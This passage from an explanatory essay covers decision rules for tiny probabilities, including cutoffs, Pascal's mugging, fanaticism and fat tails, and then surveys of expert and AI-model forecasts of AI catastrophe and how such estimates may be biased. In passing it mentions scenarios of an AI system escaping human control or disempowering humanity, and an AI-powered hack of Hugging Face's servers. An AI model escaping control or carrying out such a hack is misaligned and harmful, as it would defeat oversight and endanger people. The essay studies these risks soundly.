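| Naive | Treat any outcome below the cutoff as impossible | Describing outcomes in more detail can push all of them below the cutoff |
| Lexical | Do the same, but let ignored outcomes break ties | Can still favour an option that is clearly worse |
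| State | Ignore improbable states of the world instead of outcomes | People can also divide states into ever smaller ones |
| Tail | Rank the outcomes and ignore the extremes at both ends | Can lead a person to pay for something they could have had for free |

One response to the problem of description is to group outcomes that are equally good or bad. The household with 1,000 hazards would then count a 9% chance of losing exactly $100,000. But if each hazard would cost a slightly different amount, they would again count as separate outcomes, and all or nearly all would fall below the cutoff.

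Tail discounting avoids this by considering the chance of losing at least a given amount. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, the household ignores only the chance of four or more losses in the same year, which accounts for less than $2 of its $10,000 expected loss.

The drawback of tail discounting is how it treats probabilities near the cutoff. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) show that it can rank a risk of one hour of suffering for one person as at least as bad as a risk of a year of suffering for 10⁸⁰ people, if the first risk has a probability just above the cutoff and the second just below it.

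Tail discounting also violates the independence axiom, which leaves a person open to a money pump, a series of offers that leads them to pay for something they could have kept for free. Suppose a household ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 and otherwise follows expected value. There is a 1-in-100 chance of a dry summer, and in a dry summer there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fire that costs $100,000. If the summer is dry, the household will buy insurance for $90, since its expected loss is $100. Before the summer, however, the chance of a fire is only 1 in 100,000, so the household ignores it and considers only the 1-in-100 chance of wasting $90 on insurance. That is an expected loss of 90 cents, so the household would pay 50 cents to stop itself from buying the policy later, although it could decline the policy for free.

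The household could avoid the payment by deciding never to buy the policy and keeping to that decision. But in a dry summer, it would then refuse cheap protection against a risk well above its cutoff.

Every later attempt to fix the cutoff rule has met serious objections. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of applying a cutoff either still favours some extreme long shots or produces circular preferences, and that letting the cutoff vary with context doesn't help. The philosopher Martin Smith replaces the probability cutoff with a rule that decides which events to ignore by how abnormal they would be. He answers three objections from Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Under his rule, a person might have to consider the possibility of winning a lottery, because a win is improbable but would need no special explanation.

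### Pascal's Mugging

A person who never ignores a small probability has a different problem, which Nick Bostrom described in "Pascal's Mugging" in 2009. In Kosonen's version, a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. If the victim thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the stranger can do it, the expected gain is 1,000 happy days, and the victim should pay. If the victim doubts the stranger more, the stranger can always make up for it by promising more days.

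Buffon's cutoff would protect the victim. Monton's would not, because one in a quadrillion is twice as likely as 1 in 2 quadrillion.

Another defence is to lower the probability as the promise grows. The forum essay *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* proposes assuming from the start that very large effects are unlikely in proportion to their size. A promise 1,000 times as large would be one-thousandth as credible, so the stranger would gain nothing by raising it. This is partly reasonable, since a liar can name a large number as easily as a small one, but the defence needs evidence that credibility falls that fast. Kosonen similarly objects to giving the St Petersburg game a probability of zero, arguing that probabilities should reflect evidence and not a wish to avoid awkward conclusions.

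### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem extends beyond expected value. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, and then offers more exchanges. Each exchange gives ten times as many years at 99.9% of the previous chance, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of living any longer.

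Any theory about such choices must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** it prefers a minuscule chance of a vast gain to any good outcome that is certain.
- **Timidity:** at some point it refuses a tiny loss of probability, however much larger the gain becomes.
- **Intransitive preferences:** it can prefer each ticket to the one before, yet not prefer the last ticket to the first.

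A cutoff doesn't fully avoid recklessness. Someone who uses Buffon's cutoff would accept 9,205 exchanges and end up with a 1-in-10,000 chance of living for 10⁹²⁰⁵ years. They would then refuse the next exchange, although it is no worse than the others.

Timidity can instead come from a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas find such a limit especially implausible for harms. Suppose that, under one such theory, a year of suffering for 10 billion people is almost the worst possible outcome. Two gambles each depend on a coin flip. In the first, heads makes 10 billion people suffer for a year and tails gives one person an enjoyable day. In the second, heads makes 10⁸⁰ people suffer and tails gives one person two enjoyable days. Under this theory, the second gamble can be better, because the additional suffering makes the outcome only trivially worse.

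### Wilkinson's defence of long shots

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argued in 2022 for accepting recklessness, also called fanaticism. Kosonen's essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a simplified version of one of the arguments.

Suppose a distant planet, which nobody here can affect, has a 10% chance of containing no happy lives and, for each number from 1 to 10, a 9% chance of containing exactly that many. The safe option adds one happy life here for certain. The risky option adds 11 happy lives here if the distant planet has none, and otherwise adds nothing. The table shows the total number of happy lives in both places.

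| Total happy lives | Chance with the safe option | Chance with the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 2 to 10 | 9% for each number | 9% for each number |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The risky option differs only in moving one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best. It is therefore better for the two places together, whatever someone's attitude to risk. If events on a planet that nobody can affect shouldn't change what people do here, the risky option is also better for this planet alone. The same reasoning works for a 1-in-1-million chance of 1,000,001 lives, and for any smaller chance with a large enough gain.

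Anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny either that moving probability from a worse total to a better one is an improvement, or that the distant planet is irrelevant. But the philosopher Jeffrey Russell has shown that these two principles contradict each other if they also apply to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, such as the St Petersburg game. The contradiction disappears if the second principle is restricted to places whose prospects are independent, and Wilkinson has an argument that uses independent prospects.

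A reckless person is also vulnerable to a money pump. They value a new St Petersburg game above any prize it could pay, so after seeing the result of one game, they would pay $100 to exchange their prize for a new game. Knowing this beforehand, they would pay $50 to prevent the exchange. Money pumps therefore count against both sides, and Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive.

### Fat tails and the climate

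Expected value may be undefined if probabilities fall too slowly as outcomes get more extreme. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that this is plausibly true of humanity's future. If the future's expected value is undefined, expected value theory ranks no option above any other.

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a related result about climate change in 2009. Scientists don't know exactly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes, and they have limited data to learn from. Weitzman showed that this uncertainty can produce a fat tail, in which the probability of warming falls slowly as the warming becomes more extreme. If extreme warming could reduce consumption almost to zero, each remaining dollar would be extremely valuable, so the expected benefit of saving something for the future can be infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

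Suppose an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people who are ten times poorer, and each tenfold fall in consumption is ten times less likely than the one before.

| Future consumption | Probability | Value of an extra dollar | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of today's | 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $0.10 |
| One hundredth | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $1 |
| One thousandth | 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $10 |
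| One ten-thousandth | 1 in 1 million | $100 million | $100 |

The contributions keep growing, so the least likely outcomes dominate the total, which therefore depends almost entirely on the cutoff. Ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000 makes the total $1.10, while ignoring only those below 1 in 1 million makes it about $111. Weitzman accepted that some limit must exist in practice, for example because people wouldn't place an infinite value on civilisation, but he argued that the results would depend heavily on where economists set it.

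The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of a dollar rises fast enough as consumption approaches zero. If each fall in the table were 1,000 times less likely than the one before, instead of ten times, the contributions would shrink and the total would be finite. Nobody has enough data on extreme warming to know whether the tail is as fat as Weitzman's result requires. Nordhaus also objected that the theorem would require society to spend almost everything on preventing any tiny chance of ruin, which people don't do. This objection is weaker than the first, because people may be wrong to neglect such risks.

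### Is the probability enough?

Fat tails are also central to a dispute between Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock. Taleb (2020) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that a forecast of whether an event will happen can be a poor guide to what to do about it. A share price might have a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. It will probably rise, but the expected change is a fall of 2.3%, so a trader should bet against the share.

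The gap matters most when losses have no typical size. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than K is proportional to K^(−α) when K is large. The average loss among those greater than K is then

K × α / (α − 1).

If α is 2, the average is twice K, and if α is 1.15, it is nearly eight times K. Under a normal distribution, the average result among those more than five standard deviations above the mean is only about 5.2 standard deviations above it. The probability of "a disaster" is therefore a poor guide to the expected loss when the distribution has a fat tail, because the worst disasters are so much larger than the smallest event that counts as one.

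Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that taking precautions still requires judgments of probability, even if nobody states them. Without such judgments, anyone who can describe a worst case could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to particle colliders. Governments can't afford to prepare fully for every possible threat, so they need a way to decide which to take seriously. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done if intelligence briefings in late 2019 had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

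Tetlock and colleagues also distinguish how accurate forecasts are from how many false alarms policymakers choose to accept. In their illustration, a warning system that catches 84% of real threats raises a false alarm in 50% of cases without a real threat if it relies on superforecasters, and in 67% if it relies on ordinary forecasters. But the illustration assumes events with probabilities between 10% and 90%, and they concede that nobody knows how far training improves forecasts of much rarer events.

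Both sides are partly right, because an expected loss depends on both the probability and the size of the loss. Taleb's objection is weaker for human extinction than for wars or market crashes, because the number of deaths is not as open-ended.

Taleb also argues that many apparent cases of overestimating rare dangers are not errors. When researchers ask how many people a hazard kills, respondents may consider how bad it could become as well as how likely it is. In flood insurance, for example, the average claim is more than twice the median because a few floods destroy most of a building. If a researcher multiplied the probability of a flood by the damage in a typical one, a homeowner who pays the correct price for insurance would seem to overweight the risk by a factor of more than two.

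This can't explain the laboratory results, and Taleb accepts that people overweight small probabilities when experimenters state both the odds and a single prize. It also can't explain why households pay so much for low deductibles, because cutting a deductible from $1,000 to $500 saves a household at most $500 on a claim, however large the damage.

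## How likely do people say an AI catastrophe is, and what could distort the answers?

Applying a cutoff to the risk of an AI catastrophe requires an estimate of that risk, and published estimates range from a fraction of a percent to near certainty. These estimates became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Hubinger was supporting a warning by a colleague, Jacob Coxon.

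### Current estimates, event by event

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts from industry, academia and policy. The panel had 339 members when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The institute asked the panel about catastrophes in its ninth survey. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's overall estimates and introduces AIRO, a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a question from an older survey of researchers. The table shows these estimates beside Hubinger's and those of 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk. All group figures are medians.

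| Event | Deadline | Who answered | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | Expert panel | May–June 2026 | 0.3% |
| The same | 2050 | Expert panel | May–June 2026 | 2% |
| The same | 2100 | Expert panel | May–June 2026 | 5% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030 | Four AI models (AIRO) | September 2026 | 0.47% |
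| The same | 2050 | Four AI models (AIRO) | September 2026 | 6% |
| The same | 2100 | Four AI models (AIRO) | September 2026 | 12.3% |
| AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% |
| Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 59 safety leaders | February 2026 | 25% |
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 241 language models | November 2026 | 10% |

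The expert panel and AIRO answered nearly the same question, so their figures can be compared directly. AIRO's estimate is about one and a half times the panel's for 2030 and three times the panel's for 2050.

Estimates of different events can still conflict if one event includes the other. If AI killed everyone within ten years, that would almost certainly also count as a catastrophe by 2050. Hubinger must therefore put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10%, more than five times the panel's figure. We can't draw the same inference from the safety leaders' 25%, because people could lose control of their future without dying. One of the 59 put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Their question also didn't mention AI.

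Reports of these estimates are often imprecise about the event or the deadline. The institute says Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, but *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's deadline as "within the next decade" and then restates it as "by 2030". If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

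The word "catastrophe" can also mislead. A chart in Scribner's article shows experts giving a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030, about 70 times the panel's 0.3%. But in that survey, financial losses of $100 billion could count as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance of an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

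The other figures in the September dispute had even less in common. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Scribner's list ranges from Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. It also includes Geoffrey Hinton, who gave 10% to 20% and said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

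### How AI models forecast a catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects new forecasts every week from the four models with the highest scores on a general index of AI capability, with no more than one from each model family. Each model searches the web, chooses what to read and submits a probability with a short explanation and its main sources. The dashboard shows the median, which is the average of the middle two forecasts. At launch, the forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% by Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so replacing a single model could move the median of 6% considerably.

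AI models are good at forecasting ordinary events. One matched superforecasters in July 2026 on the institute's own test, ForecastBench. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. But success on such questions doesn't show that a model can tell a 0.5% chance from a 0.05% chance. AIRO puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months at 0.01%. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is no higher would take about 30,000 similar, independent cases without a catastrophe.

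*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested how well language models forecast extreme outcomes for quantities that grow faster and faster until something stops them, such as simulated epidemics. More capable models made worse forecasts of the upper extreme because they extended the growth too aggressively. The same happened with real data on COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation. Scoring the forecasts on a single cutoff, such as whether cases would exceed a certain number, hid the problem and made the more capable models look better. If models reason about AI in the same way, AIRO's estimates could be too high, but nobody has tested this.

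By contrast, Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress itself every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did.

In AIRO, each model's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was about 1.4 times as high when the question assumed faster AI progress than the model had forecast. This figure deserves less trust than the main forecasts, because Alexander reports that about a year earlier AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

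The models' answers aren't independent of human opinion either. Kauk's 241 models had no web access, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. When researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls or forecasters. AIRO's models can also look up such figures online, so agreement between AIRO and human experts would be weak evidence that either is right.

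### Two earlier surveys

Hadshar and the institute describe how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent months in 2022 making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The AI experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more.

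In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Each respondent randomly received one of three versions of a question about the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One version had no deadline, one had a limit of 100 years, and one asked only about harm caused by humans' inability to control AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey, each version's median was 5% or 10%. A separate question about "extremely bad outcomes" also had a median of 5%.

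AI Impacts takes this agreement as evidence that the result doesn't depend on wording. But the version about loss of control describes only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome in the version with no deadline. Its median was nevertheless 10%, compared with 5% for the version with no deadline. People made a similar error when they offered more for flight insurance covering death from terrorism than for insurance covering death from any cause. In the AI survey, however, different people answered each version. Since people tend to give round numbers, a small difference between the groups could also have moved the median from 5% to 10%.

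### Which way could the answers be wrong?

Overweighting affects choices, not beliefs, so it does not by itself distort an estimate. The table lists other findings about small probabilities that do apply to beliefs, or plausibly could, along with the errors they might cause.

| Finding | Possible effect on estimates of AI catastrophe | Evidence from AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage scales and familiar numbers attract answers | Too high | One survey that changed the answer form |
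| Errors near zero can go further up than down | Averages too high, medians unaffected | None, so this is inference |
| Vivid harms seem more likely | Too high | One audience study with no comparison group |
| People who answer differ from those who don't | Either, but probably too high among safety specialists | Partial checks in one survey |
| People neglect dangers they have never seen happen | Too low | None, so this is inference |
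| People treat very small risks as zero | Too low | Some forecasters answered exactly zero, but perhaps for good reasons |
| Experts trust one picture of the future too much | Too low if they underestimate AI progress | Tested on AI milestones, not on catastrophes |

The distortions are hard to add up, because nobody has measured most of them and the same person can be subject to several.

### Whole percentages

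The best evidence that the form of the answer matters is that the college graduates' median for extinction by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that the answer format inflated its own 5% figure. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1. Many researchers gave answers above 10%, which are even harder to explain as attempts to express a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines had presumably had more time to notice an error, yet their figures were similar to the others' or slightly higher.

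These replies are evidence against simple rounding, but weaker evidence against the possibility that many people have no definite number in mind and choose one that sounds suitably small. The agreement between the survey's versions isn't evidence against that possibility, because every version asked for a probability without giving examples of other rare events.

Whole percentages are less of a problem for the expert panel. Its median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is 0.08% if AI progresses slowly, so at least half of the experts were willing to answer well below 1%. They could still be pulling their estimates towards familiar numbers. If they did so as strongly as people distort stated odds in gambles, with a sensitivity of 0.68, an answer of 0.3% would correspond to an undistorted belief of about 0.02%, 5% to 1.3%, and 25% to 17%. The correction is proportionally largest for the smallest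 estimates. It is speculative because the 0.68 comes from choices about money.

### Who chooses to answer

People who think AI is safe rarely make a career of preventing AI disasters, so a high median among 59 safety leaders is unsurprising. Their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, don't represent the views of AI researchers in general. The 2022 tournament had a milder version of this problem, since 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The effective altruism movement pays particular attention to existential risk. Estimates from well-known individuals may also be biased, because sceptics often decline to give a figure.

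AI Impacts tried to avoid such selection. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, told them only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and paid those who took part. Nearly everyone who began the survey finished it, and only 10.3% had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject a little or very little, the median estimate was still 5%.

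This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the median. It is weaker evidence about the researchers who didn't respond, because only 15% of those contacted took part. About half of the answers to the extinction question were 5% or more, but those answers came from only about 8% of everyone contacted, and the views of the other 85% are unknown. They may well be similar, since AI Impacts found only modest differences between the demographic groups that responded more often and those that responded less often.

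Differences in who chooses to answer a survey can shift the average estimate more easily than the median. Suppose one researcher in ten puts the risk at 20% and the rest put it at 1%. If the worried researchers are four times as likely to answer, the average rises from 2.9% to nearly 7%, but the median stays at 1%. The 1,321 researchers who answered the 2023 question that set no deadline for a catastrophe gave a median estimate of 5% and an average of 16.2%. Selection could produce such a gap, but so could real disagreement, or errors in estimates near zero, which have more room to be too high than too low.

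Researchers' concerns look different when they are asked an open question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that included an open question about what worried them most about AI. Based on the answers, the team wrote an article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with a subtitle saying that the survey "suggests not". Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks than benefits. The answers date from the summer of 2024, and AI Impacts points out that the response rate was only 4%.

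These answers are compatible with a median of 5%, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The open question avoids one source of bias, since it doesn't suggest extinction to respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for how it framed its questions.

A newer survey suggests more concern among researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But people can share that view on policy while disagreeing widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

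### Before and after a talk on extinction

In March 2026, Nate Soares argued to an audience at Harvard that sufficiently advanced AI would threaten humanity with extinction. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After he spoke for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

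The average probability people gave for extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same band both times. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look larger than it was. Among people who had known little about the subject, answers rose by 12 percentage points on average, and nobody gave a lower answer. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their answers and none raised them.

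The study shows that an hour of argument can change newcomers' estimates, but it doesn't show that the change was an error. They may have heard good reasons to worry. They may also have responded to a vivid picture of human extinction, or felt that a higher answer was expected of them. A comparison group that heard the same arguments without the vivid scenarios would help separate these effects.

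The form of the survey also pushed the results up. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The lowest option was "under 5%", which Kestin and Soares counted as 2.5% when they calculated averages, even for someone who believed the chance was 1 in a million. Most people who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are probably already interested in the danger, which would explain why their initial estimates were so much higher than those of the researchers in the 2023 survey.

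### Quiet years and fast progress

No AI system has caused a catastrophe on this scale, and people who learn from experience tend to neglect risks they haven't seen happen. But as with warnings of other rare events, a year without a catastrophe is only slight evidence of safety. Someone who thinks a 10% risk per decade and no risk at all are equally likely should respond to such a year by lowering their confidence in the 10% risk from 50% to 49.7%. The record is even less informative if the danger comes mainly from systems that don't exist yet.

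Smaller incidents can have the opposite effect. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) suggests that Hubinger's remark may have attracted so much attention because it followed an AI-powered hack of the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an incident can be evidence of danger, but it also gives people something easy to picture.

Mistakes about the speed of progress probably matter more. The expert panel gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

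| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A forecaster who accepts these figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80% would put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1.8%. If the chance of rapid progress should have been 60%, the estimate should have been 3.4%. Underestimating progress, as superforecasters did when they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an olympiad gold medal, could therefore make the panel's overall estimate too low. But even a forecaster certain of rapid progress would reach only 5%, so most of the gap between the panel's estimate and Hubinger's must come from different views about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it. In their written explanations, some panel members expected smaller disasters to prompt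 protective measures before a tenth of humanity died.

### Are the numbers worth having?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that they aren't, at least for governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways in which a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic:

- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nothing sufficiently similar to extinction by AI has ever happened.
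- **A theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. No comparable theory covers technology and politics.
- **A track record.** A forecaster who predicts elections well has not shown any skill at predicting extinction.

They add that a track record could not show that someone exaggerates rare dangers. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the squared rule.

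These numbers are so large because only one in a hundred of the example's questions has a true probability below 1%, and luck on the others makes the difference between the forecasters hard to detect. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 questions would be enough under either rule. It might be possible to find that many practice questions like Karger's about lightning deaths, but skill at them might not carry over to AI, so the lack of similar past cases is the better argument.

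Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. Besides selection, they blame the logarithmic scoring rule, under which uncertain forecasters can expect to score best by reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. Someone who gives equal credence to 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001% would report 0.34%, far above the middle value. But the average is the right figure to use in a decision, because the expected number of deaths depends on it.

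Their political argument applies whether the estimates are too high or too low. They hold that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that anyone who wants to restrict AI development therefore has to justify the probability. They don't object to all forecasts about AI. Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced the expert panel, which also forecasts outcomes people will be able to check, such as AI's share of American electricity use.

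AI Impacts concedes that researchers' guesses are unreliable, but replies that governments can't avoid guessing, because rushing or regulating a technology means betting on how large its benefits and harms will be. Suppose a government values each life at $10 million and turns down a $1 billion programme that it believes would halve the risk of a catastrophe killing 800 million people. It is acting as if the chance of the catastrophe were below about 1 in 4 million. If it states its estimate, others can at least criticise it. One reader made a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, questioning how they could know that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk.

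The reply shows that decisions involve implicit probabilities, but not that a survey's median is better than the guess it would replace. AI Impacts argues more modestly that its survey refutes the frequent claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, even if every individual figure is wrong.

Harford raises a different objection, that exchanging such figures may be a poor way to begin a serious conversation about AI. People make predictions to pass the time, attract attention or build a reputation, as well as to guide decisions. Even an accurate figure can leave out what a decision-maker needs. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether mainframes or laptops would supply it. Similarly, an estimated 5% chance of catastrophe doesn't show whether the main danger is a terrorist with an engineered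 virus or an AI system that escapes human control, and the two call for different precautions.

Harford is more positive about forecasts of smaller harms, because people can observe these harms and may learn something from them about larger ones. The panel gives a 62% chance that AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 30% chance of such an event by 2035.

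## How can a small estimate of AI catastrophe be used without rounding it to zero or inflating it?

Readers can easily misuse the expert panel's estimate of a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, either by dismissing it as close to zero or by reacting as they would to a 20% chance. Researchers have tested several ways to help people use small probabilities, though mostly with floods, accidents and medical risks.

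### Familiar risks and longer periods

A probability such as 1 in 1 million means little to someone who has nothing to compare it with. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether people could tell safer chemical plants from more dangerous ones when given the probability of a serious accident and comparisons with other risks, such as dying in a car accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to do this, especially comparisons at different points on the probability scale, which let them draw on their own feelings about familiar risks.

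A 2% chance is about the chance that a house at the edge of the official American flood zone will flood within two years. But the choice of comparison can sway readers either way. An estimate of 2% looks large beside a 1-in-14-million chance of winning a lottery and small beside the 26% chance of a flood during a 30-year mortgage, so it is safer to compare it with both more likely and less likely events. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* warns that people may also reject a comparison with other hazards if it seems condescending.

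Another method is to state the risk over a longer period. *High Stakes Decision Making* cites research in which people were more willing to wear seat belts when told of a 1-in-3 chance of a serious accident over 50 years of driving than when told of a 1-in-100,000 chance on each trip.

Six online experiments with nearly 10,000 participants tested whether this effect lasts. In the simplest, people had $95 and chose in each round between losing 45 cents for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. Half read the chance of a loss in one round, and half read that there was a 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds. The experimenters paid about one participant in 100 according to their choices. Those who read the 30-round figure were 11.7 percentage points more likely to take the sure loss in the first round. The difference was 15.2 points when the experimenters described the choice as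 flood insurance. It was only 5.7 points among people from flood-prone counties, 72% of whom bought insurance even when they read the yearly figure.

The effect lasted for all 15 rounds, even though participants saw after each round whether the loss had occurred. Among people from flood-prone counties, it disappeared immediately after a flood and later returned. However, 15 rounds in one sitting are a much weaker test than 15 years of paying premiums.

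Another of the experiments described the same 1% yearly risk over several periods:

| What participants read | Increase in first-round purchases, compared with "1% in one year" |
|---|---|
| 5% over 5 years | 14.1 points |
| 10% over 10 years | 16.0 points |
| 26% over 30 years | 17.3 points |
| 87% over 200 years | 16.8 points |

A five-year period was therefore enough to produce most of the effect. But this conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year, which few people believe about AI. At a constant rate, AIRO's 0.01% chance of a catastrophe within 12 months would grow to about 0.7% by 2100, but its forecast for 2100 is 12.3%, so a long-term figure for AI has to come from a separate forecast.

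### More concern or better judgment?

People who buy more insurance have not necessarily judged the risk better. In one of the six experiments, some participants faced a premium of almost three times the expected loss. The higher price reduced purchases by about 10 points, but there was no sign that it weakened the effect of the 30-year figure. The longer period made people more willing to insure whether the policy was a fair deal or a poor one. When participants saw both the yearly and 30-year figures, their purchases fell between those of the groups that saw only one, which suggests giving both is a reasonable compromise.

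*Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand* (Bradt, 2019) tested three ways of changing how people respond to a flood risk. The 320 participants imagined owning a house with a 1% yearly chance of $75,000 in flood damage, which makes the fair premium $62.50 a month. One group received a short lesson in reading probabilities as frequencies. Another read the 30-year probability, and a third read the same figure with pictures of floods and descriptions of recent hurricanes. A control group read only the yearly probability.

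The control group would pay $58.30 a month on average, close to the fair price. The lesson lowered the average to $49.63, and the pictures raised it to $71.46. The 30-year figure alone had no clear effect, but with about 80 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest one. Bradt concludes that nudges work better than training for selling more insurance, but neither the pictures nor the lesson brought people closer to the fair price.

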